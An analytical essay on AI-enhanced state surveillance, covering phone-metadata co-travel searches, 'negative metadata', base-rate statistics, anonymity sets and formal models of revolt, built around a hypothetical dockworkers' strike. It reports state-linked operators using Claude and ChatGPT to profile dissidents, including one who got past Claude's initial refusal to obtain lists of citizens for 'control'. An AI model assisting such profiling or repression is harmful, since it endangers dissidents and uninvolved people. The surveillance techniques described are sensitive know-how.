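# AI-Enhanced Surveillance and the Detection of Organised Resistance

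## What surveillance has to find, and what hiding can reveal

AI-enhanced surveillance is the use of machine-learning software to collect, search and interpret records of what people do, say and look like. Governments use it for ordinary policing, border control and war. Some also use it to look for organised resistance, meaning people who coordinate to oppose those in power, openly or in secret, peacefully or not. The Indian government has used surveillance technology and AI against waves of student protests, as Inzamam and Kar reported in *In Modi's India, somebody is always watching* (2026). Operators tied to state bodies in China, Iran and Mali used the language model Claude to profile dissidents or build interception software, according to *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report by Anthropic, which makes Claude.

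People who expect surveillance often try to evade it, for example by using encryption, wearing a mask or leaving a phone at home. These steps may work, but they may also leave traces that an investigator can treat as evidence that the person has something to hide. Detectives have always used evasion as a signal in this way, and software can now do so across a whole population at once, as a police platform in Xinjiang did. If hiding reliably exposed the people who hide, a government with enough data could stop opposition before it began.

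### Six dockworkers plan a strike

Suppose six dockworkers in a port city of 600,000 want to organise an illegal strike. The government obtains metadata from every phone company, meaning records of who communicated or moved, when, where and for how long, but not what was said. Its street cameras match faces against the identity-card register. Only the oldest worker has a police file, from an earlier dispute.

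At first the six dockers take no precautions. They ring one another, send messages about wages, and meet on Tuesday evenings in a flat near the docks with their phones in their pockets. This is already clandestine organising (hidden preparation for resistance, such as meetings, recruitment, training and fundraising), because they keep the plan from their employer and the police. But every call leaves a record with the phone company, and every phone registers with nearby masts. The NSA's *Summary of DNR and DNI Co-Travel Analytics* (2012), an internal study by the US National Security Agency that later became public, describes a tool called Chalkfun, which searched for phones that had been in the same network locations as a given phone within about an hour. A similar search on the oldest docker's phone would probably turn up the other five after a few Tuesdays, along with the upstairs neighbours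 and anyone who takes the same bus.

Call records can suggest what people are planning as well as whom they know. *Your phone metadata is more revealing than you think*, a PBS report, describes a participant in the MetaPhone research project who called locksmiths, a hardware shop, a hydroponics supplier and a cannabis accessories shop within three weeks. The researchers inferred that the participant was starting to grow marijuana. The dockers' calls to a print shop and a labour lawyer might support a similar guess about their plans.

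Somebody has to look at those calls first, though, and it is hard to tell from a distance whether six colleagues who meet on Tuesdays are organising resistance or playing cards. The base rate, the share of the population that belongs to the group being sought, is one in 100,000 here. A search can flag an innocent person (a false positive) or miss someone it was meant to find (a false negative). When the base rate is this low, false positives can far outnumber correct identifications.

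The six then take more care and start switching their phones off as they approach the flat. *Mobile Phones*, a guide from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, explains that if ten people travel to one building and all switch their phones off at the same time, anyone who examines the operator's records might conclude that they attended one meeting and thought it sensitive. Landau (2020), in *Categorizing Uses of Communications Metadata*, calls such an absence "negative metadata" and mentions French police who used the times and places at which phones were switched off to find criminals with stolen credit cards. The NSA study describes a plan at DSD, then Australia's signals intelligence agency, to look for phones that are switched off just before two travel paths converge. The security technologist Schneier (2026), in *AI and Spying*, gives a similar query for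 all pairs of phones that moved towards each other, were switched off, and came on again an hour later while moving apart. This query would also match two friends who meet at a cinema and switch their phones off during the film.

Other precautions can also make the dockers stand out. An encrypted messenger hides what they write, but the phone company can usually still tell that a phone connects to the service. That reveals almost nothing in a city where a third of adults use the app, but if only two hundred people use it, an analyst has a short list. Separate phones for the committee may be worse. Landau notes that software can now search for groups of four or fewer people who communicate only with each other. The dockers' everyday phones would never match such a search, because everyone also rings their family. But if an analyst raised the limit to six, it would closely match six phones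 that the committee bought for the strike and used for nothing else. If a docker does ring his family from the new phone, an analyst can connect it to his old one because, according to EFF, the combination of numbers a person calls is so distinctive.

Leaving the phones at home avoids most of this, and EFF rates it harder to detect than switching them off together, but it still leaves a gap in a routine. A docker's phone that has moved every Tuesday evening now lies still. IARPA's *HAYSTAC* fact sheet describes a 44-month programme in which the US intelligence agencies' research body models normal human movement to pick out departures from it. Competing teams simulate the movements of a full population, insert particular activities, and try to find what the other teams inserted. According to IARPA's *Finding a Needle with HAYSTAC*, the event of interest is often not directly observable, but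 anomalies in the movement around it can still inform an analyst. The programme's targets are to identify 80% of anomalous activity and to generate normal-looking activity that is only 10% detectable. The second target depends on the assumption that someone who understands a routine well enough can fake one, as a docker might try to do by sending his phone to the pub with a cousin.

The timing of the search matters too. In *Identifying People Using Cell Phone Location Data*, Schneier (2023) doubted that the people who attacked power stations in Washington State would have been protected by switching off their phones, because so few others in the area would have done so at exactly those times that the police could probably investigate them all. But the attacks had given the police a place and a time to search, which they don't have before a strike.

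### From collection to action

*I want the deal that the US government got* quotes a 2026 court brief in which employees of AI companies define AI-enabled mass surveillance as the ability to "monitor, analyze, and act on" a population's behaviour continuously and in real time. Because "analyze" covers three jobs that can succeed or fail independently, it helps to divide the path from watching people to suppressing them into five steps: collection, detection, identification, interpretation and action.

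Collection is the gathering and storing of data. Before recent AI arrived, it grew mainly because sensors and storage were cheap. Schneier points out that stored data lets investigators conduct surveillance backwards in time. Once the police suspect the oldest docker, they can look up where he was last spring. AI has since made collection systems easier to build. Anthropic found that a single consultant working for the national security authorities in Mali used Claude to build a platform that could intercept communications on all of the country's mobile operators.

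Detection means finding people in a whole population whom nobody previously suspected. The government needs it to find five of the six dockers. Automated tools can help by detecting anomalies, as in HAYSTAC, and by using language models to read text in bulk. One Iranian unit in Anthropic's report had Claude analyse hundreds of thousands of social media posts and selected 39 opposition accounts to monitor. However, people who post against the government in public are easier to find than people who plan in a flat.

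Searches that begin with a known person are easier still. The NSA collected phone locations in bulk to find unknown associates of known targets by looking for intersecting movements, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *NSA's haul* (2013). A search for the dockers could start this way only because one of them has a file. Some governments start from a category of people instead. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes a user with likely government ties who asked ChatGPT to help write a proposal for a model that would warn of inflows of "high-risk" people connected with the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China.

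Identification means finding out who a person already of interest is. A camera outside the flat records a stranger's face, face-matching software attaches a name to it, and linked databases add an address, a bank account, an employer and relatives. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that powerful AI can assemble scattered and individually innocuous data into a comprehensive picture of anyone's life (Axios, *AI's mass surveillance problem*, 2026). *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six AI systems in countries from the United States to China and lists the centralisation of administrative data for law enforcement among the features that enable authoritarian practices.

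Detecting resistance and identifying the people involved are separate tasks, though talk of all-seeing cameras often confuses them. On the day the strike begins, for example, nine hundred dockers stand at the gate. This is overt collective action, meaning visible group action such as a protest, strike or riot. The police have nothing left to detect, but they want names, which face matching is well suited to supplying. Masks can hinder this identification, although they cannot conceal the strike. The same cameras were far less useful a month earlier, when they recorded six people entering a building and matched five of the faces to files that showed no wrongdoing. A government's success in naming demonstrators is therefore poor evidence that it could have found the organisers beforehand.

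Interpretation means deciding what a flagged pattern indicates. The NSA study raises the problem of "incidental" co-travellers, who move alike but have no connection to one another. It suggests that an analyst might separate them from real associates by looking at contacts and at security habits such as frequent power-downs and handset swapping. Evasion here only helps to sort people whom another search has already found.

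Language models change this step more than any other. Schneier distinguishes surveillance, which records where people went and whom they talked to, from spying, which captures what they said. He argues that surveillance became a mass activity years ago, while spying still required a person to listen to the conversations and make sense of them. A model that summarises speech and text removes that limit, and an official could then ask it for everyone who is planning to attend a political protest. Such a model can also be wrong about the card players. Schneier acknowledges that these tools miss important things and make mistakes, as humans do.

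Action is what enforcers do with the result. Anthropic reports that in one Chinese case an operator got past Claude's initial refusal and obtained guidance that named ten private citizens for "control", which covered intercepting petitioners, coercive summonses and close monitoring. Software can draft the list, but somebody must still be willing to deliver the summons. Acting against opponents before they can mount an open challenge is called preventive repression. *The global net* (Anna, 2026), a newsletter on surveillance, relays a report that Indian police used facial recognition to identify and arrest people on their way to protests.

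People change their behaviour in response to surveillance and repression, which changes what later surveillance picks up. Repression can cause backlash, an increase in resistance. Even without arrests, surveillance can have a chilling effect, in which people give up lawful activity because they fear being watched. For example, dockers who have never heard of the strike plan may stop going to the union's social evenings. Other people practise preference falsification, publicly expressing loyalty they do not privately feel, so a government that relies on software to read everyone's posts may collect a lot of insincere praise.

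### Informers and clerks

None of the five steps is new. By 1988 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had 91,015 full-time employees and 189,000 unofficial collaborators, according to the BStU, the German agency that took charge of its files. That was roughly one for every sixty people in a country of about 16 million. They opened mail, eavesdropped, and broke into apartments. Clerks linked records through central card indexes, including one for persons and one for aliases, according to BStU's *About the archives*, which gives the length of the surviving files as 111 kilometres. The NZ Herald puts the card index at 39 million cards.

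An informer on the docks could give the police information that no phone record contains. He could hear about the strike in the canteen, even if everyone's phone was off, and report which of the six was serious. He could also lie, accuse someone because of a grudge, or keep quiet out of sympathy.

Automation comes closer to replacing the clerk. Landau recalls that Patrick Fitzgerald, the American prosecutor who investigated the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, had to sift through several books of printed call records to show that the plotters had been in contact. A computer now does this in moments. The same is happening to analysts' work. Anthropic reports that a Chinese intelligence unit for religious affairs has shrunk from many teams to one office, which produces thousands of investigations a month with an AI assistant. Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, said in Axios'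 *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) that AI is making state surveillance cheaper and more efficient rather than fundamentally changing whom governments target. His judgement is about operations that one company caught on its own service, and it leaves open whether cheaper analysis will also find opponents nobody would have thought to look for.

### Two forms of the claim

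The idea that hiding gives people away has a strong and a weak form. In the strong form, anything the dockers do to avoid observation leads the police to them. This is true only if every precaution leaves a trace that the government collects, innocent people rarely leave the same trace, and someone interprets it correctly in time to act. If any of these conditions fails for even one method of hiding, the strong form is false.

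The weak form of the claim, that evasion sometimes raises suspicion, is hard to deny. A precaution is informative whenever organisers take it more often than other people do. It is less clear how much more often they take it, and whether the extra suspicion is enough to lead anyone to the flat. The answers may differ between precautions and change as habits change. For example, a messaging app that only activists use this year may be on every phone in the city two years later.

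The difference between the strong and weak claims matters for entrenchment, a state in which nobody can realistically remove those in power. A ruler may last for decades without being entrenched if removal remains a realistic possibility. If the strong claim were true and enforcers reliably acted on what surveillance found, organised resistance could no longer remove a government, although elections, coups by insiders and defeat in war might still do so. The weak claim implies only that organising becomes riskier or slower. The question applies both to people who rule with AI's help and to AI systems that might hold power themselves.

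No single kind of evidence covers the whole path from collection to action. Statistical theory can show how often a search of a given accuracy would be right at a given base rate, but not how accurate any real search is. Formal models in economics and political science derive what rulers and opponents would do if they reasoned about surveillance in specified ways, so the results depend on those assumptions. Secret police archives from Guatemala, Poland and East Germany document what real agencies knew and how they used it, but contain no files on organisers the police never noticed. Comparisons across countries and Chinese prefectures can test whether more surveillance goes with less protest, although it is hard to distinguish protests that the police prevented from protests that nobody wanted to hold.

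Technical experiments measure how well software finds disguised traffic, hidden networks or masked identities, usually under more controlled conditions than a city's. Police software and court records can show that officials treat concealment as suspicious, which bears directly on the weak claim, but these sources seldom include people who hid successfully. Uprisings since 2019 in heavily watched countries test the strong claim harder, at least where participants prepared in secret rather than protesting spontaneously. Surveys and interviews can record decisions that otherwise leave no trace, such as staying at home or leaving a phone behind, although respondents who fear the government have good reason to answer cautiously.

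## The statistics of finding a few organisers among millions

How much suspicion a precaution should raise depends on how many organisers there are, how often they take it, and how often everyone else does. Bayes' rule combines these quantities into the chance that a person flagged by a search is an organiser. It can show whether the traces the six dockworkers leave would lead anyone to them.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

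The rule is simplest in terms of odds. In the dockers' city one resident in 100,000 is an organiser, so the odds that a resident picked at random is one are 1 to 99,999. Suppose that a test then flags this resident. The odds change by a factor called the likelihood ratio, which is the chance that the test flags an organiser divided by the chance that it flags anyone else:

*odds after the flag = odds before the flag × likelihood ratio*

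*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981), a paper on how economic models should represent information, starts from the same formula. Milgrom calls a signal neutral if it is equally likely whichever possibility is true. Its likelihood ratio is then 1, so it does not change the odds.

Police who act on a list of flagged people care about its precision, the share of people on it who belong to the group the police are looking for. Odds of 1 to 3 after the flag mean a precision of 25%. Precision depends on the base rate in the population that the police search as well as on the accuracy of the test, though the two measures are easily confused.

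### Ten threats in a million

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, consider a system that scans a million people, of whom ten are real threats, with 99% accuracy. If that means the system flags 99% of the threats and clears 99% of everyone else, it flags about ten threats and about 10,000 innocent people. Its precision, the share of flagged people who are real threats, is therefore roughly 0.1%.

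Accuracy alone is a poor measure of how well a program finds rare threats. If ten people in a million are real threats, a program that flagged nobody would be 99.999% accurate but would find none of them. For half of the flagged people to be real threats, a program that caught all ten could wrongly flag only ten innocent people, or about one in 100,000.

A government can also test the flagged people again. The table shows what happens if it applies a second and a third test and keeps only the people whom every test flags. Each additional test correctly classifies 99% of organisers and 99% of everyone else.

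| Tests | Threats still flagged | Innocents still flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 9.9 | about 10,000 | 0.1% |
| Two | 9.8 | about 100 | 9% |
| Three | 9.7 | about 1 | 91% |

Three tests turn a useless list into a good one only if their errors are independent, meaning that an innocent person flagged by the first test is no more likely than any other innocent person to be flagged by the second. In practice, errors tend to have causes that persist from one test to the next. Every test that uses movement or call records may flag someone who works nights, visits a sick relative at odd hours and keeps a second phone for work.

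Suppose that 500 of the 10,000 innocents are people of this kind, whom every test flags. The second test then leaves about 595 innocents instead of 100, and the third leaves about 501. Precision after three tests is about 1.9% instead of 91%, and further tests of the same sort cannot raise it above 2%. A test using a different kind of evidence, such as an informer's report, might clear the night workers at once.

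Repeated testing also loses more of the real threats if each test misses many of them. Three tests in a row that each catch 70% of threats would together catch 34%, or three or four of the ten.

### Evasion as a test

A precaution against surveillance can itself help identify organisers, especially if few other people take it. Suppose that a million people include 1,000 organisers, and that 90% of the organisers use a tool for hiding, such as an encrypted messenger. If 1% of everyone else uses it, the users are 900 organisers and 9,990 other people, so about 8% of users are organisers, compared with 0.1% of the population. If 40% of everyone else uses it, there are roughly 400,000 users, and only about 0.2% of them are organisers.

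The organisers behave identically in both cases, but the likelihood ratio falls from 90 to 2.25 because more of the other people use the tool in the second case. The ratio can never exceed one divided by the share of other people who use the tool, so in the second case it could not exceed 2.5 even if every organiser used it. A common precaution is therefore weak evidence that someone is an organiser, even if all organisers take it.

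A rare precaution may also be weak evidence if organisers are even rarer. If ten of the million people are organisers, nine of them use the tool, and 1% of everyone else does too, fewer than one user in a thousand is an organiser. The dockers' messenger is more dangerous for them because it has only two hundred users in the city. If all six dockers use it, 3% of its users are organisers, and detectives can check all two hundred by hand.

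When 1% of non-organisers use the tool, someone who does not use it is about a tenth as likely as the average resident to be an organiser. An organiser who gave up the messenger would look less suspicious on this test, but the police might then be able to read their messages.

An analyst could try to combine many weak signals. Five independent signals with a likelihood ratio of 2.25 each have a joint ratio of about 58, enough to raise the probability that someone is an organiser from 0.1% to about 5%. However, people who care about privacy are likely to both encrypt their messages and switch off location tracking, so the second signal adds less than it would if the two were independent.

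### Anonymity sets

*Anonymity Loves Company* (Dingledine and Mathewson, 2005), written by developers of Tor, similarly argues that popularity makes an anonymity network safer for its users. Tor relays internet traffic through a series of servers so that no single server reveals the whole path. If Alice, Bob and Carol all use such a network and one of them writes to Dave, an eavesdropper may learn that all three are users, but not who sent the message. The three are an anonymity set, meaning everyone who, as far as an attacker can tell, might have taken the action of interest. Each new user enlarges the set and so protects the existing users, even if they never communicate with one another.

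An organisation therefore cannot build such a network for itself alone, because every connection would point back to it. The six phones that the dockers bought only for the strike had this fault. A technically stronger tool can also protect people less than a weaker one if it is so inconvenient that hardly anyone else uses it.

The size of an anonymity set can overstate the protection it gives. Dingledine and Mathewson point out that a user is in a set of three even if the attacker is 98% suspicious of her and 1% suspicious of each of the others. Users also split the set when they behave differently. One early anonymous email network let people choose how much padding to add to disguise the length of their messages, and anyone who chose an unusual amount stood out. A large set gives no protection against an attacker who can watch both ends of a Tor connection, because the attacker can match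 sender to recipient by the timing of the traffic.

How well an anonymity network protects a user also depends on who else uses it. In Dingledine and Mathewson's example, a lone user who is joined by a thousand Communists becomes anonymous, but everyone now takes the user for a Communist. A thousand random citizens would make the user hard to profile. In terms of Bayes' rule, the Communists enlarge the crowd without lowering the share of people in it whom the police want. Dingledine and Mathewson add that a network with a bad reputation may attract powerful attackers who do not mind exposing all its users to find a few.

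A new tool gives the least cover at the start, when it has few users. Dingledine and Mathewson suggest that hobbyists and others who need protection only from weak attackers should join before people at serious risk. It is uncertain whether enough ordinary people will join, even if they dislike being watched. *Perception Games and Privacy* (2014), a game-theory paper, gives an example in which readers worry about what their choice of blog reveals about them. They may all settle on the same blog, so that the choice reveals nothing. In another stable outcome, readers of each type pick their favourite blog, revealing their type.

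### Silence as bad news

The calculations above treat ordinary people's habits as fixed. But if hiding attracts suspicion, innocent users have a reason to stop, and each one who stops makes the rest look more suspicious. If, in the 1% example, nine in ten innocent users give up the tool and the organisers keep it, the share of organisers among its users rises from 8% to 47%.

Economists call this process unravelling and have worked out when it runs to completion. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller of boxes that hold between zero and 100 apples. The seller knows the number in each box and can stay silent about it, but cannot lie. A seller with 100 apples will say so, because buyers would otherwise suspect that the box holds fewer. A seller with 99 then has the fullest of the unlabelled boxes and the same reason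 to speak, and so on down to zero. If a seller says nothing, buyers can conclude that the box is empty.

Milgrom proves a more general version, in which a salesman holds several pieces of data about a product and can conceal any of them. The salesman can always reveal everything, so buyers never rate a product's quality lower than they would under full disclosure. Their ratings must also be right on average across all products, so they never rate one higher either. In equilibrium the salesman therefore discloses everything that matters, and the buyer treats any omission with what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism".

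The law review article *Unraveling Privacy* (Peppet, 2011) applies the result to personal information. One of its examples is a company that was installing iris scanners across the Mexican city of León. Convicted criminals had to register, and the company expected everyone else to volunteer. A company executive said that opting out "puts more of a flag on you" than taking part. If privacy unravelled completely in this way, the strong claim that hiding exposes the people who hide would be close to true, because everyone else would have disclosed their information.

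Complete unravelling needs conditions that surveillance rarely meets. Grossman and Milgrom both assume that disclosure is free and truthful, and Milgrom's buyer can also detect when the salesman is holding something back. An innocent docker has no document that proves he is not planning a strike. He can unlock his phone at a checkpoint, but so can an organiser who has left the incriminating phone at home, and the officer cannot rule out a second phone. Milgrom mentions but does not solve the case in which the buyer does not know how much information there is to disclose.

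Unravelling also stops if the observer draws the wrong conclusion from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had participants play a game in which a sender could disclose or withhold a piece of information. Senders disclosed good news but withheld bad news, whereas with complete unravelling they would have disclosed both. How much they withheld depended on how they expected receivers to react, and these expectations were accurate on average. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence. An experienced security service may be more suspicious, much as Peppet expects insurance companies to be.

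An observer who suspects that someone is hiding something may still be unable to tell how serious it is. Peppet cites Alan Mathios's research on salad dressings, which found that low-fat brands carried nutrition labels while fattier ones did not. Shoppers could guess that an unlabelled dressing was fatty, but they could not tell the fattiest dressings from the moderately fatty ones. Organisers may likewise be hard to distinguish from people who are hiding an affair or a debt.

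Others refuse to disclose on principle. In a study that Peppet also discusses, Chapman, Conlin and Dickert-Conlin examined roughly 3,000 college applicants who could choose whether to submit their scores on the SAT, an American admissions test. Among applicants who had done reasonably well, women and African-Americans kept their results back more often than others did, perhaps because they considered the test unfair. People who use encryption because they object to surveillance would likewise stay in the anonymity set even when staying put them at a disadvantage.

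Default settings can keep people using encryption even if they have no convictions about it. Dingledine and Mathewson note that most users leave a program's defaults alone as long as they work. If a popular messenger encrypts everything automatically, its users never decide to hide, so an observer can infer little about them from their use of it.

### The calibration dilemma

Anastasopoulos and Lian use the arithmetic of rare events as part of a broader argument against the idea that AI will let autocrats predict and pre-empt opposition. Any predictive system needs a threshold at which it labels a person, a message or a piece of behaviour risky. Lowering the threshold catches more challengers but also more innocent people, whose mistreatment provokes backlash, while raising it spares innocent people but misses real opponents. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this "the autocrat's calibration dilemma"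 and argue that better AI can shift it but not remove it. In their account, governments tighten controls at sensitive moments and then abruptly loosen them, as China did with its Covid restrictions after the protests of November 2022.

They give three reasons why the dilemma should persist. Dissent is so rare that a government scanning a whole population will always get large numbers of false alarms. Citizens adapt to surveillance, and officials distort the data that the software receives.

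Adaptation is a version of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops working once people know it has become a target. If the police start visiting users of the rare tool, organisers may respond by using it only as often as everyone else does. The likelihood ratio then drops from 90 to 1, so use of the tool no longer helps to identify them. But most of them have lost the tool's protection and must organise more slowly or take other risks.

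Adaptation can also spoil the data a government uses to build its next model. *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes the abstract of a paper on the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma". According to the abstract, citizens who fear repression behave strategically, so more repression leaves less useful information in the training data and makes the AI perform worse. This seems most plausible for models that detect opinions, because people can stop criticising the government online more easily than they can stop carrying a phone to work.

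Officials distort data to protect their careers. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect local authorities to suppress alerts when the central government demands stability and to inflate them when it demands vigilance, and they expect private vendors to overstate how reliable their products are. They also cite a 2022 case in Henan province, where officials reportedly turned bank depositors' Covid health codes red to stop them travelling to a protest. The case shows how easily officials can misuse an automated system, but it is poor evidence of a calibration problem, because the officials already knew whom they wanted to stop and were not misled by a badly chosen threshold.

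Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI can confirm the identity of someone the state already suspects, but they regard sifting millions of people without prior suspicion as different in kind, not degree. For a test of guilt, Bayes' rule suggests that the difference is one of degree, though very large. If the police already think there is a one in ten chance that a man is an organiser, a flag from the same 99% accurate test raises that chance to about 92%. The practical question is how a government could raise the chance before the test from one in 100,000 to one in ten.

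### Cheap review, tolerant rulers and known contacts

Software could do the checking. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that alerts pile up because humans must verify them, but language models may remove much of this bottleneck. The Chinese religious-affairs unit that Anthropic described produces thousands of investigations a month from a single office, so it might get through 10,000 alerts in a few months. If the automated review were as good as the second test in the table, and independent of the first test, it would leave about 110 people for human detectives.

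Anastasopoulos and Lian write that no amount of processing power can change the arithmetic of rare events. This is true of a single test with a fixed error rate, but a government with more processing power can run more tests, though it cannot create independent evidence. A model that reanalyses the same call records would probably make the same mistake about the same night workers, and if organisers discuss nothing sensitive by phone, it has little else to analyse. The 99% figure is also only an assumption, and experiments with real detectors are needed to show how far it holds.

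A government might also accept the false positives. A ruler who weighs only the harm from each kind of mistake should act against everyone flagged if missing one organiser would be worse than troubling all the innocent people flagged for each organiser. After one test in the example, there are about 1,010 innocent people for each organiser, so acting makes sense if the ruler considers a missed organiser more than 1,010 times as bad as a wrongly flagged citizen. That may well be the case if action means a warning or a travel ban, but it is less likely if it means imprisoning 10,000 people.

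A test with low precision can still deter people. In the same example, joining the resistance raises a person's chance of being flagged from 1% to 99%, even though nearly everyone the police visit is innocent. Deterrence depends on the gap between those two rates. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that citizens learn from false positives that compliance does not guarantee safety. This would not undermine deterrence with a test this good, but it would if organisers adapted so well that they were barely more likely to be caught than anyone else.

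The dilemma therefore depends heavily on how much backlash threatens a ruler, which statistics cannot determine. East Germany's secret police kept watch on many people who posed no threat, and the state lasted for four decades. Anastasopoulos and Lian attribute the Iranian government's survival of the January 2026 uprising to extreme violence, which suggests that some rulers will harm a great many people to stay in power. But every false positive makes work for the people who carry out orders. At a precision of 0.1%, they would have to pursue about a thousand people for each real threat. Lian's later article *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, as summarised on Journal of Democracy's *Jie (Jason) Lian* page, argues that enforcers can shirk, defect or disobey.

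Links between suspects weaken the dilemma more directly, because they raise the base rate. Suppose the oldest docker, who has a police file, has 200 contacts, including the other five organisers. The base rate among his contacts is 2.5%, compared with one in 100,000 for the city. The 99% accurate test would flag the five and about two innocent people, a precision of roughly 70%.

However, his innocent contacts resemble the organisers more than typical residents do. Many work the same shifts, drink in the same bars and have the same complaints about wages. If the test wrongly flags 10% of them instead of 1%, precision falls to about 20%. The dockers could also avoid direct contact with the oldest man and pass messages through friends. The police would then have to search his contacts' contacts, who might number 40,000, and even at the original 1% rate the test would flag about 400 innocent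 people along with the five.

Links can help even when the police have no suspect to start from. The earlier example had ten threats in a million people. If everyone has 200 contacts and the ten all know one another, an innocent person on the list after the first test has about two contacts who are also on it by chance, while a real threat has about eleven. The police could look for unusually dense groups within the list and might find most of the ten without a second test. Anastasopoulos and Lian's arithmetic leaves this out because it scores each citizen separately.

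But false alarms can form dense groups too. A test that wrongly flags one member of a night-shift crew may flag all twenty, who also know one another. Organisers are harder to find if they limit their contacts. If each of the ten knows only two of the others, the expected number of flagged contacts falls from eleven to about four, which is much harder to distinguish from chance.

Cheap review and network searches still depend on somebody's definition of an organiser, which distorted data can badly skew. If local officials label petitioners as threats in order to seem vigilant, a model trained on their files will flag more petitioners, and a second model trained on the same files will probably flag the same people. Detectives can discover some false positives by investigating the people flagged, but they usually learn of a false negative only when someone they missed does something visible,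 so a government may have little idea how many organisers fall below its threshold.

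## Formal models of surveillance, fear and revolt

An organiser whom the police fail to detect endangers the government only if other people will follow him. Economists and political scientists have built mathematical models of when people follow and what a ruler can do to stop them.

### Ten dockers and their thresholds

*Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) seeks to explain why some revolutions surprise even their leaders. Each person in the model has a private preference about how the country should be run and expresses a public one, which may differ. Publicly supporting either the government or the opposition brings rewards, and those for supporting the opposition increase as it grows. People also lose integrity when they misrepresent their private preference, and those who misrepresent it most lose the most. Nobody expects to change the outcome alone, so each person weighs only these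 personal gains and losses, and switches to the opposition once it appears to reach a certain size, called that person's threshold.

Suppose that ten dockers would each join a strike once a certain number of the others had walked out, and that these thresholds are 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. Nobody is willing to go first, so all ten stay at work. Then a foreman refuses one of the men with a threshold of 1 leave to see his dying mother, and the man's threshold drops to 0. He walks out, the other man with a threshold of 1 follows, then the man with a threshold of 2, and so on until all ten are on strike, even though the other nine men's preferences have not changed.

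A false rumour could have done the same. If the dockers had believed that one colleague was on strike, the two boldest would have walked out and the rest would have followed. In one of Kuran's examples, the opposition loses all its support if people expect less than 20% of the population to back it, and gains everyone's if they expect more. A small change can also halt a strike. If the man with a threshold of 3 gets a promotion that raises it to 5, three dockers walk out and the other seven stay.

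Thresholds are invisible until people act on them, so a quiet country may be either content or close to revolt. Kuran recalls that the CIA judged Iran an island of stability sixteen months before its monarchy fell in January 1979. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, privately told associates in spring 1978 that the Shah would survive. Kuran later applied the same reasoning to the revolutions of 1989 in *Now out of Never*, which argues that East Europeans who hid their dislike of communist rule misled everyone, including themselves, about the chances of an uprising.

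Surveillance makes it riskier to strike first, since the police can easily identify and punish a man who strikes alone. If fear adds one to every threshold, nobody starts the strike, although the dockers are as angry as before. Face matching may also raise the thresholds of those who would join later, if they had counted on being anonymous in a crowd. Surveillance also hides how many would follow, because dockers who suspect that someone reads their messages will not tell one another that they would strike, so each may think he is almost alone.

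Detection could be very valuable to a government here. If the police arrested the man with a threshold of 0 before he walked out, the other nine would stay at work, unless the arrest angered one of them enough to take his place. But until the foreman refused him leave, this man had a threshold of 1, the same as another docker, and he may not have known what he would do. The ten had no committee, plan or secret phones for the police to find. Even if organisers' attempts to hide always exposed them, a government could still fall to people who had never organised.

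### The dictator's dilemma

The economist Ronald Wintrobe described the dictator's dilemma in *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998). The more a ruler threatens people, the more afraid they are to say what they think, so he knows less about their views and has more reason to feel insecure. A standard example is Nicolae Ceaușescu, Romania's communist leader, who addressed a crowd that party officials had assembled in Bucharest in December 1989. He evidently expected cheers and was shocked when people jeered, and within four days he was dead.

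*Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) turns Wintrobe's idea into a game between a ruler and an opposition. Neither knows whether the ruler is popular, but both see a public signal, such as a cheering crowd. Popular rulers always get cheers, and unpopular rulers get them more often if their regimes are more repressive. The ruler then decides whether to mobilise his security forces. Mobilising guarantees his survival but has a cost, which is lower in a more repressive regime. The opposition sees his choice and decides whether to challenge him. A challenge succeeds only if he is unpopular and has not mobilised.

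Some invented numbers show when the dilemma arises. Suppose that 30 of 100 such rulers are popular, and that the opposition will challenge a ruler who has not mobilised if it thinks he is more than 40% likely to be unpopular. All 30 popular rulers get cheers. In a mild regime, 14 of the 70 unpopular rulers get them too, so a ruler who hears cheers is unpopular in 14 cases out of 44, or 32%, and the opposition stays at home. In a harsher regime, 35 unpopular rulers get cheers, the figure rises to 35 out of 65, or 54%, and the opposition will challenge. The ruler must then either pay for forces he may not need or trust cheers that are more often false than true. He does best to trust them if mobilising would cost him more than 54% of what power is worth to him.

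Under very harsh repression, 63 of the unpopular rulers still get cheers, so cheering reveals little about a ruler's popularity. But the ruler already pays the security forces and so mobilises them every time. Ignorance of the ruler's popularity is therefore most dangerous at middling levels of repression, where cheering is unreliable and force is still expensive.

A partly rigged election can help such a ruler. In the middle case, he could rig it so that all 30 popular rulers would win, along with 20 of the 35 unpopular ones. A winner would then be popular 60% of the time, just enough to deter a challenge, so the ruler would survive in 50 cases out of 65 instead of 30. Secret data about public opinion would not deter the opposition like this, because the opposition has to see the evidence.

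Secret data could still help the ruler decide when to mobilise. Phone records, purchases and movements look promising because people produce them without meaning to express an opinion. In Gehlbach and colleagues' main model, a more repressive ruler can use force at less expense but has poorer information about his popularity. Passive data collection might improve his information without making force more expensive. If he knew that he was popular, he could save the expense of mobilising, and if he knew that he was unpopular, he could mobilise in time. An unpopular ruler would still face some risk. If only unpopular rulers mobilised, keeping the troops in barracks would suggest that the ruler was popular, so an unpopular ruler would be tempted to bluff by keeping them there, and the opposition would sometimes challenge him.

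Passive data may not reveal what the ruler needs to know. A docker's phone shows that he goes to work every day, but not what he would do if forty colleagues walked out. The ruler also faces a dilemma, because surveillance deters people only if they know about it, but they behave most candidly when they do not. Passive collection probably eases this dilemma without removing it.

### Can AI deepen a ruler's misreading?

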